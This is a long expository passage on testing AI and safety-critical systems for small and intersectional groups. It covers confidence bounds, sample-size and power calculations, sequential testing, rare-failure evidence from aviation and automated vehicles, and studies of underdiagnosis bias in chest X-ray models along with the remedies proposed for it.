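The argument for using narrow groups is that broad ones can hide a serious problem, as in the blood flow example. Researchers on algorithmic fairness call groups that combine several traits intersectional. These groups are hard to test because there are so many of them. Combining n traits with two values each produces 2ⁿ groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups in a European example that combines six traits, including nationality, ethnicity and gender but not age. A test of 10,000 people would have an average of about four in each group.

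One proposal, from the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues, relaxes the standard for small groups:

(group's share of cases) × (difference from the overall rate) < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. This makes the test statistically manageable, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it gives the weakest protection to minorities. If ε is half a percentage point, a system could miss every member of a group that makes up less than 0.5% of cases and still pass. A developer could also make a system look fairer by including fewer members of the group in the data.

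Himmelreich and colleagues would apply one standard to every group and let the regulator choose the burden of proof. An optimistic regulator accepts the system unless the data show that it fails the standard for some group, while a pessimistic one accepts it only if the data show that it meets the standard for every group. The optimistic rule could tempt a developer not to collect data that might reveal a problem. In experiments with existing datasets, this temptation was weak because models usually improved with more data from the group. The pessimistic rule is safer, but with 2,592 groups of four people each, it would reject every system.

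The objection to relaxing the standard is convincing, but a regulator can accept it without testing every combination. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) keeps the same standard for all groups but tests only those above a minimum share of the population. Some traits also do not need to be divided into groups. The FDA's draft, for instance, includes a test that uses all the volunteers at once to measure how an oximeter's bias changes with the typology angle. *Going beyond the means* describes a continuous measure of skin tone as ideal but notes that it can be impractical in large trials, most of which have used just two groups, light and dark.

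### Legal and privacy limits on group data

A threshold for a group is of little use if nobody may record who belongs to that group. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, or that concern health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The AI Act adds an exception for correcting bias, but the version adopted in 2024 required makers to delete the data once they had corrected the bias, so a later check might require new data. National law can be stricter. In 2007, France's Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect data on ethnic origin for research on diversity.

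Small groups make privacy harder to protect. If a hospital publishes results by age, ethnicity and diagnosis, and only one patient is of a given age and ethnicity, anyone who knows that patient can learn the diagnosis. Measuring skin pigmentation instead of asking about race does not avoid the problem, because the measurement may still suggest a person's ethnicity. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that hospitals do not routinely measure pigmentation, so doctors use race instead.

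These limits restrict monitoring more than testing before sale. A maker can ask 150 volunteers for permission to measure their skin, but a hospital cannot easily ask every patient who has worn an oximeter.

### Criteria for choosing groups

A regulator could begin with groups for which a plausible mechanism would make the system perform worse. Pigment and weak blood flow both affect the light that reaches an oximeter's sensor, while a patient's nationality does not. This criterion removes most of the 2,592 combinations and reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a real difference. Researchers still disagree about exactly how pigment causes the error, so repeated findings in new data should also count as grounds for including a group.

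Severity matters because a miss harms some groups more than others. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro also found a weakness in detecting degenerative joint disease, but considered it unlikely to matter clinically. Missing a collapsed lung that has no drain can be fatal, so those patients should be tested separately even if they are a small minority of cases.

Measures of a group's size should include the number of people affected, not only their share of the test set. A group that makes up 0.1% of patients has 100 members in a trial programme with 100,000 patients but 50,000 in a health service that treats 50 million. The limit on failure rates should not be looser for a small group, but a regulator may reasonably spend less on testing that group separately.

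The remaining criterion is whether testers can identify the group's members and find enough of them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking out the relevant subsets within the test data, which requires records showing which cases belong to each subset. People with dark skin and low blood flow meet this criterion, because a colorimeter can measure skin color and many oximeters display the perfusion index, a measure of blood flow. When a group has too few members to test, the regulator should say so. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, flags such groups instead of testing them, and does not treat an inconclusive result as evidence that a model serves a group equally well. If the mechanism of failure is plausible and the harm severe, the regulator could require the maker to recruit more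 members of the group, or restrict the system's use for them until the maker has done so.

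## How much data it takes to test a small group

Suppose a maker tests a device on 40 members of a small group, all of whom have the illness it looks for, and the device detects every one. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could still be several per cent. If the device misses a fraction p of cases, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

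p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 40 people the bound is about 7.5%, so the test does not show that the device meets a per-group limit of 5%. To show that, the maker needs 59 cases with no misses, 93 with one, or 124 with two.

A device that meets the limit will often fail such a small test. In the invented example, System B misses 3% of cases in group N, well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 17% chance of detecting all 59 cases. Statistical power is the probability that a test will demonstrate a claim if the claim is true. For 80% power to show that B meets the limit, the maker would have to test about 630 members of N who have the illness.

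These numbers assume independent cases, but repeated measurements of the same person are not independent. Under the FDA's draft for oximeters, each volunteer would supply about 20 pairs of measurements, so 38 volunteers with the darkest skin would supply 760 pairs. If the errors in any two pairs from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, those 760 pairs contain only as much information as 760 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 72 independent ones. Hospital records have the same problem. In one comparison, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculates detection rates for two racial groups from 43 hospital visits by 38 patients and 31 visits by 24 patients.

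### Failures too rare to test for

Under the 3/n rule, testing a system against aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, 50 times the lifetime flying hours of the 1,000 airplanes in the aviation example. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. If a system just met that target, engineers running 10,000 copies of it day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

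Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough, because the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from one program and estimated that its engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

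t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours must first observe a billion hours without failure, or have very good reasons to trust the program before the test starts.

Cars fail more often than aviation's limit allows, but fatal crashes are still rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they matched American drivers' record of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

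| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The vehicles' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred vehicles driving non-stop at 25 mph would take about 12 years to cover the shortest of the distances for deaths and 500 years to cover the longest.

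Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the required 275 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September. But the 275 million requirement applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The comparison is also with an average for all American roads, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026).

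More frequent events take far fewer miles to test. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, this is roughly 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In Atlanta, Waymo had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes after 5.4 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, so Waymo's cars would have a 30% chance of having none even if they were no safer.

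The distance required to test a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the harm. If a group accounts for 2% of road deaths, showing that automated vehicles kill its members no more often than human drivers do would take almost 14 billion miles (275 million ÷ 0.02) without a death in the group. Injuries are easier to test for, but still difficult. Waymo's safety website reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a reduction of 76, which implies about 82 expected crashes and 6 actual ones. A group that makes up 5% of injured pedestrians would account for about four of the expected crashes. Even if none of the six actual crashes involved this group, the upper bound on its risk would be 73% of its risk from human drivers (3 ÷ 4.1).

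Software updates complicate all these calculations. *Certified Control* (2021) says that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven before the change. This is too strict if the change is small and engineers know what it affects, but a retrained neural network may behave differently for a group that nobody considered.

Engineers sometimes try to avoid long tests by combining parts that they assume fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of children, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same child in one case out of 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this assumption usually fails for software because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose all the misses occur among the 10% of children who are hardest to detect, and each sensor independently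 misses a tenth of them. Then both miss the same child in one case out of 1,000, ten times as often. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

### Comparing two groups

Most medical devices have failure rates of a few per cent, so a test does not have to run for centuries, but members of the group who have the illness are scarce. Under a gap limit or the baseline rule, the regulator also has to compare two estimates, each with its own random error.

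Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people such a comparison requires. If both groups are the same size, the number of ill people in each is

m = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power. To detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 5%, a tester needs

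m = 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

ill people in each group. If 2% of people have the illness, finding 431 of them means screening about 21,600 members of the group. If the group makes up 5% of the population and the tester recruits without regard to group, that requires about 431,000 people.

This last figure is somewhat higher than the comparison requires. A sample of 431,000 would include more than 8,000 ill people from the majority, so the tester would know the majority's failure rate almost exactly. About 290 ill members of the small group would then be enough, which means recruiting about 290,000 people.

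The size of the gap matters even more than the size of the group. Detecting System A's 10-point gap would take fewer than 100 ill people in each group, while detecting System B's half-point gap would take about 16,800, more than three times as many people as group N has. A test large enough to detect a large gap can therefore be much too small to confirm that two groups fare equally well.

A tester can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the smallest gap a test of a given size can reliably detect. *KAISEN* does this for simulated patients grouped by 15 traits. The gap in error rates between age groups was 11 points, which was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 people with the disease, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 traits, the observed gap was smaller than the test could reliably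 detect.

### Who has to prove what

Under the optimistic rule from the previous section, a regulator accepts a system unless a test finds a significant difference between groups. Under the pessimistic rule, the test must show that any difference is within a permitted margin. With unlimited data, the two rules would rarely disagree about a clearly fair or clearly unfair system, but with a small sample, the optimistic rule tends to accept a system and the pessimistic rule tends to reject it.

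The table compares an unfair system, which misses 10% of the small group and 5% of everyone else, with a fair one, which misses 5% of both. Under the pessimistic rule, the maker must show with 97.5% confidence that the small group's failure rate is less than 5 points higher than everyone else's.

| Ill people tested in each group | Unfair system passes because the test finds no significant difference | Fair system fails because the test does not show a gap below 5 points |
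|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 79% |
| 100 | 73% | 63% |
| 200 | 52% | 37% |
| 431 | 20% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | under 1% |

The first column shows how strong a maker's incentive to test few people can be under the optimistic rule. Under the pessimistic rule, a small study hurts the maker of a fair system, so that maker has a reason to recruit more people. Engineers call the risk of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The optimistic rule limits the producer's risk to 5%, while the consumer's risk depends on the size of the study. The pessimistic rule limits the consumer's risk to 5% instead, so it is the producer's risk that varies with study size.

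Singh and colleagues consider the optimistic rule suitable for outside auditors, who want to be able to conclude that a system is unfair, and suggest that a company auditing its own system might prefer the pessimistic one. The optimistic rule makes sense for an auditor who has no control over the maker's data. But when a regulator is deciding whether to allow a sale, the maker chooses how many people to test, so the burden of proof should fall on the maker, at least for groups large enough to recruit.

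When a group is very small, its size alone can decide the result under either rule. With a per-group limit of 5%, a group with fewer than 59 cases can't pass under the pessimistic rule, even if the device never misses. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, a "no-power" zone in which a group is too small for any result to prove discrimination. The paper covers favourable and unfavourable decisions rather than misses. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members.

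Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing the observed gap with a fixed cutoff, without accounting for uncertainty, leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones.

A better approach is to allow a third verdict. The regulator passes a group if the whole confidence interval is below the limit, fails it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise calls the result unresolved. With 3 misses in 40 cases, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%, so the result is unresolved for a limit of 5%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends the same label for groups in which a test cannot confirm a disparity. Its researchers planted the same gap in groups of different sizes, and their method confirmed it in about 9% of runs with groups of 5 people and 95% of runs with groups of 120.

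Another reason not to force a verdict is that even a change in rounding can decide whether the system passes when a group's result is close to the limit. *Same Model, Different People* reran fairness audits with different numerical settings, such as how precisely the computer stored numbers. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

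### Testing many groups at once

A per-group limit requires a system to pass in every group, which becomes harder as the number of groups grows. Suppose an acceptable system has an 80% chance of passing the test in each of ten groups. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Raising the 11% chance to 80% requires each test to have a power of about 98%, which takes roughly twice as many people in every group. The 11% figure is too low if the groups overlap, as women and people over 65 do, because their results will then tend to agree.

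A system has to pass in every group, so adding groups makes approval harder, and the maker might ask for a looser standard of proof to compensate. But the regulator does not need a stricter standard to protect the public. If each test wrongly passes an unacceptable failure rate at most 5% of the time, a system that is unacceptable in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, however many groups are tested, because it has to pass in that group too.

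An auditor who searches for a difference in any group has the opposite problem. If the system is equally good for all ten groups and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to test each group at the 0.5% level. This reduces the overall false-alarm rate to 5% or less, but it also lowers the power of a comparison with 431 ill people in each group from 80% to 50%. Restoring 80% power would take about 730 ill people in each group.

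Recent audit methods are designed to control false alarms without losing as much power, but their results are mixed. *FairTree* (2026) splits people into subgroups according to how badly a model performs. Both versions kept false alarms near 5% in simulations, but one had almost no power to detect moderate differences. The other still worked well when the minority was 100 of 500 people, but many subgroups that matter are smaller. An older search method, SliceLine, found differences only with settings that produced far too many false alarms. The method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) kept false alarms below 5% and reliably flagged the group that exceeded its tolerance, but the simulation had only two groups.

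Even without a formal test, the group with the highest observed failure rate tends to look worse than it is. If a device misses 5% of cases in all ten groups and a tester examines 100 cases from each, the highest observed rate will average about 8.6%. Observed rates vary most in small groups, so those groups are the most likely to have the highest rate. In *KAISEN*, the largest gap was for combinations of race and insurance, where the smallest group contained about three people with the disease. As with groups found by a search, the remedy is to measure the failure rate again in new cases.

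### Making do with fewer cases

The most direct remedy is to recruit a higher proportion of people from the small group than its share of the population. In the earlier example, screening 21,600 people from each group would require 43,200 in total, instead of 290,000 with unselected recruitment. Singh and colleagues show that it is most efficient to take slightly more people from the group with the higher failure rate, because estimates of a 10% rate vary more from sample to sample than estimates of a 5% rate. The best split takes 58% of the ill people from that group, but it reduces the total by only about 2% compared with an equal split.

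Recruiting people who already have a diagnosis would reduce the number needed much further, since 862 people would be enough for both groups. But doctors may have diagnosed them because their illness was easy to see. The device might then do much better in the test than it would on undiagnosed patients, as with the collapsed lungs that already had a chest drain. Oversampling also works only if the people a tester can find resemble the rest of the group. Volunteers from one city hospital may not represent an ethnic minority that lives mostly in the countryside.

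#### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the tester stop as soon as the result is clear. Repeating an ordinary test as data come in causes too many false alarms, because each look at the data is another chance for one. Five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that avoids this. Suppose a failure rate of 5% is acceptable and 10% is not. The tester starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 2 after every miss (10% ÷ 5%) and by about 0.947 after every detection (90% ÷ 95%). The device fails the test if the ratio reaches 4.75 and passes if it falls to 0.0625. With no misses, passing takes 52 detections. With these boundaries, a device with a 10% failure rate passes about 5% of the time, and one with a 5% failure rate fails the test about 20% of the time.

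A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 183 cases. Wald's test takes about 114 on average if the failure rate is 5% and 65 if it is 10%, so it exposes fewer patients to a bad device. However, an individual test can last much longer, especially if the true rate is between 5% and 10%. The tester also has to choose the boundaries in advance and learn promptly whether each result was correct. If the easy cases arrive first, the device may pass before any difficult ones do.

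#### Borrowing from similar groups

A hierarchical model estimates a group's failure rate partly from its own cases and partly from those of similar groups. In a simple version,

estimate = (misses in the group + k × r) ÷ (cases in the group + k),

where r is the average failure rate in similar groups and k is the number of cases that this average is worth. The more alike the groups have been, the larger k is. Suppose r is 2% and k is 100. If a device misses 3 of 40 people by bad luck, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the model's estimate is (3 + 2) ÷ 140, or 3.6%. This reduces false alarms and also corrects the tendency of the worst group to look too bad.

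But the model relies on the group being similar to the others. The invented oximeter in the previous section missed 1% or 2% of people in three combinations of skin tone and blood flow but 20% in the fourth. If a test includes 40 people from the fourth group and the device misses 8, the model reduces the estimate from 20% to (8 + 2) ÷ 140, or 7.1%. This would hide most of the problem in the group that needs protection. With 1,000 people from that group, the estimate would be above 18%, but a tester with that many people would have little need for the model.

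Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar weakness in arguments from a developer's record. If every one of n earlier projects met its target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

After eight successes, the probability that the next project will succeed is only 90%, assuming it resembles the old ones. They note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The same arithmetic would apply to a device that has met its limit in eight groups and is about to be used on a ninth.

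Stronger prior evidence can shorten a test considerably. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a limited claim, such as a stated probability that the failure rate is below a certain value, and then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this reduces the required distance without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that a similar model could carry some confidence over to a new software version. But the shorter test is only justified if the initial claim is, and a developer with sound reasons for confidence in the average failure rate may have none for a group that earlier tests left out.

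#### Simulation

Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and other alternatives because real driving takes too long. In a few days, a developer can simulate a million children crossing a dark road and include situations too dangerous to stage. This reduces random error to almost nothing but does not reduce errors in the simulation. If the simulated children reflect light like small adults, the developer will get a very precise failure rate that may not apply to real children.

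Real tests can check a simulation, but the 3/n rule applies to them too. If a car detects a child dummy in all 100 track tests, the failure rate could still be 3%, even if the simulated rate is 0.01%. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. When a failure occurs in simulation, engineers can look for it on the track.

#### Provisional approval

When no practical test can show before sale whether a system meets the acceptable failure rate for a small group, a regulator can allow limited use and collect the missing data from that use. Kalra and Paddock call for pilot studies and for rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

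In the earlier monitoring example, a month of cases was enough to distinguish a 3% failure rate in group N from a 10.5% rate, provided staff discovered every miss. A regulator could get similar evidence from a trial of a new system in clinics that serve a tenth of the population, which would have 500 cases from N in a year. If staff checked every case with a second test, they could also treat many of the people the system missed.

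Whether this is fair to N depends on how its members would fare under the existing system. That system misses 12% of them, or 60 of the 500, so even the worst result would be an improvement. If it missed only 3%, the same trial could expose N to 37 more misses, and the regulator would be experimenting on the group it means to protect. The approval should also expire on a fixed date unless the maker supplies the evidence. Otherwise the maker can keep selling the system for years while the result for N remains unresolved.

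Monitoring a system after sale needs the same statistical care as testing it before sale. *KAISEN* simulated an alarm that goes off when the gap between two insurance groups widens. At one setting, the alarm went off falsely 27 times and missed 8 real changes. Nearly all the missed changes came from different simulated populations than the false alarms did, so an alarm level that suits one hospital may be wrong for another.

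#### When a group is too small for statistics

None of these methods can do much for a group of a dozen people, such as patients with a very rare heart defect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking instead at which features the system uses, how membership of the group could affect its output, and how people use it in practice. An engineer might show, for example, that an oximeter's software ignores pulses as weak as these patients have. That would justify a warning even if nobody had yet recorded a miss. But failing to find such a mechanism would be weak evidence that a device is safe for a group, because nobody fully understands why some oximeters read too high in dark skin.

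## Whether protecting the worst-served group costs the others: medical imaging

In the invented example, System B protects group N better than System A does but misses more people in group M. The example assumes this trade-off. Much of the evidence on whether real systems face one comes from medical imaging, where large public datasets record patients' age and sex and sometimes their race.

### Whom chest X-ray programs miss

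Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three American collections. A network can label an image "no finding", meaning it detected no disease. The failure rate is the share of ill patients who get this label.

In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the failure rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients with more than one of these traits, and it was highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In a collection from the National Institutes of Health, the rate was highest for men and people over 80, though the test set included few people over 80.

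Groups with more misses generally had fewer false alarms. The networks too readily labeled patients in these groups healthy, since more random errors would have raised both rates.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that failure rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with text instead of disease labels. On 666 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, it roughly matched or outperformed three radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its failure rates differed more between groups than theirs did. The result is least certain for the smallest groups. Black women make up 2.6% of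 CheXpert, which would be about 17 of the 666 images. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, CheXzero's failure rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) gives examples in which LLaVA-Rad, a model that describes X-rays in words, identified a condition in a patient from one group but missed the same condition in a patient from another. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often this happens.

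### Where the gaps come from

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the 2021 study could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) make a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

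#### Different disease rates

Some groups are ill more often than others. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is four times as common in people without a finding as in people with one. The probability that the patient has no finding is then

(9 × 4) ÷ (9 × 4 + 91) ≈ 28% for the older woman and

(21 × 4) ÷ (21 × 4 + 79) ≈ 52% for the younger one.

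A network that can infer a patient's age from the image and uses a 50% cut-off would classify only the younger woman as healthy. Although both probabilities are correct, the network would miss more illness in younger women. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore expect a single cut-off to produce unequal failure rates, and think developers can correct this by adjusting the cut-offs or training data.

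#### Wrong labels

Software extracted most of the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of those labels were correct. Accuracy was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, but did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

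The reports may also be wrong if doctors overlook illness more often in some groups. The test labels would then contain the doctors' mistakes, so a network that copied those mistakes would look accurate, and one that detected the overlooked illness would appear to raise false alarms. A regulator needs more reliable test labels than this to apply a limit on failure rates. However, labelling software cannot explain all the gaps, since CheXzero also had them on the 666 images, which radiologists had labelled.

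#### Harder images

Disease may be harder to see in some patients. Older people often have several conditions, and breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) tested the breast tissue explanation by cropping the breasts out of the images, but the gaps between men and women remained.

#### Shortcuts in the model

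A network can also use a patient's apparent age, sex or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how well they could predict these traits from the networks' internal features. Networks whose features predicted age better tended to have larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for the "no finding" label. This does not prove that the shortcut caused the gaps, because a network may encode a trait without using it.

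How easily a network can tell groups apart also determines which groups are harmed by wrong training labels. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) trained networks to recognise patients' groups. The networks scored 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs and 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers then relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained new networks to detect disease, and tested them on the original labels.

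Where groups were hard to tell apart, with scores below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Where they were easy to tell apart, accuracy fell in the mislabelled group, and the other group was mostly unaffected. Suppose an image has a 60% chance of showing disease. If the network can identify the patient as a member of the mislabelled group, it learns a probability of 60% × 0.75 = 45%, which is below a 50% cut-off, so it misses the disease. If it cannot, and the group makes up a fifth of such patients, it learns 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 60% = 57% and still detects the disease. With more wrong labels, a network that cannot distinguish the groups could miss disease equally often in both, and a limit on the gap between groups would not reveal the problem.

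#### Why the cause matters

The cause of unequal failure rates makes little difference to a patient whose illness the program misses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that failure rates should be equal even if disease rates differ, and Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. A new cut-off can correct for different disease rates, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to read the images again.

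### Ways to close a gap

The most obvious remedy is more data from the group the system serves badly. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that X-ray programs often did worse for a group when the training set included fewer of its members. If a developer cannot find enough real patients, synthetic images may help. *FairGen* (2026) reports that adding them raised a model's score for men from 0.71 to 0.74, and that the gain did not come from lowering the better-served group's score.

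Better images can help when disease is hard to see. A hospital could retake an underexposed X-ray or use another type of scan for patients whose anatomy hides the disease. This takes time and money, and sometimes exposes the patient to more radiation, but it does not make the program worse for anyone else.

Developers can also change the training, for example by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss, as group DRO does, or by penalising features that reveal a patient's group. Retraining a very large model may be impractical. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, chose a demographically balanced set of worked examples to include in the model's instructions, without changing the model itself. This reduced the gaps between gender, racial and ethnic groups while accuracy remained high.

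### A separate cut-off for each group

The easiest remedy is often to lower the program's cut-off for the worst-served group. The drawbacks depend on why the program misses more cases in that group.

Suppose a program scores every image, and scores above 1.5 count as a detection. In the majority, scores average 0 for healthy people and 3 for ill people, with a standard deviation of 1. The program misses more ill people in the minority. This could be because everyone in the minority scores half a point lower, or because only the ill people in it score half a point lower, since their disease is harder to see.

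| Group | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Failure rate | False alarms among healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Minority, all scores lower | 1.5 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Minority, all scores lower | 1.0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Minority, disease harder to see | 1.5 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Minority, disease harder to see | 1.0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

If all the minority's scores are lower, a cut-off of 1.0 for that group gives it the same results as the majority. If the disease is harder to see in the minority, the same cut-off reduces misses but more than doubles false alarms. In a minority of 10,000 people, 2% of them ill, the program would then detect about 18 more ill people and raise about 900 more false alarms. The majority's results stay the same in both cases.

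Real data contain both patterns. In MIMIC-CXR, Zhang and colleagues found more misses but fewer false alarms in Black patients than in white patients, and no significant difference in how well the model ranked ill patients above healthy ones. This resembles the case where all of one group's scores are lower. The model was much worse at ranking older patients, so a new cut-off could reduce misses in that group only by raising more false alarms.

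If staff cannot tell who belongs to the minority, the hospital has to lower the cut-off for everyone. The majority's failure rate would then fall to 2.3%. Among the 190,000 people in the majority, 2% of whom are ill, the program would detect about 170 more ill people but raise about 17,000 more false alarms. The majority would therefore receive most of the extra false alarms that come with detecting 18 more ill people in the minority.

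Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to setting a separate cut-off for each group. The right cut-off is hard to estimate for a small group, and the number of cut-offs grows quickly as traits are combined. People also describe their own race inconsistently. These objections are weaker for age and sex, which hospitals usually know.

Separate cut-offs also cannot always equalise both the failure rate and the false-alarm rate between groups. If the disease is harder to see in the minority, they can do so only at useless extremes, such as flagging every patient. To equalise both rates at useful cut-offs, the developer would have to add random errors to the majority's results.

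### What happened when researchers compared methods

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten methods intended to improve fairness or robustness. The researchers trained more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on the worst group's score, the gap between groups or the overall score. The test could have missed a modest improvement, but it gives little reason to expect a large one from these methods.

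A much simpler step, changing which trained version of a model is kept, did help. Developers usually train several versions with different settings and keep the one with the best overall score. When Zong and colleagues instead chose, from the same versions, the one with the best score for its worst-served group, that group did significantly better and the overall score was not significantly lower.

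The highest-ranked method, SWAD, averages a model's parameters over many training steps. It consistently improved every group's scores but sometimes widened the gap, because some groups gained more than others. A limit on the gap between groups could therefore reject the better model, as with the pedestrian detectors. Zong and colleagues suggest prioritizing the worst-served group in diagnosis, and aiming for equality between groups only when allocating scarce resources such as intensive care beds.

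Other methods narrowed the gap without helping the worst-served group. Zhang and colleagues tested three that add a penalty for unequal error rates during training. As they increased the penalty, the gaps in both types of error shrank to zero, but the models became worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in every group. No method they tested improved results for the worst-served group more than training the model on equal numbers of images from each group.

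Yang, Zhang and colleagues had more success, at least with patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and some of the methods closed it with little change in the overall score. But a smaller gap and a stable overall score do not show whether misses fell in one group or rose in the other. For some diagnoses, the fairer models did worse on other measures, such as how well their predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates.

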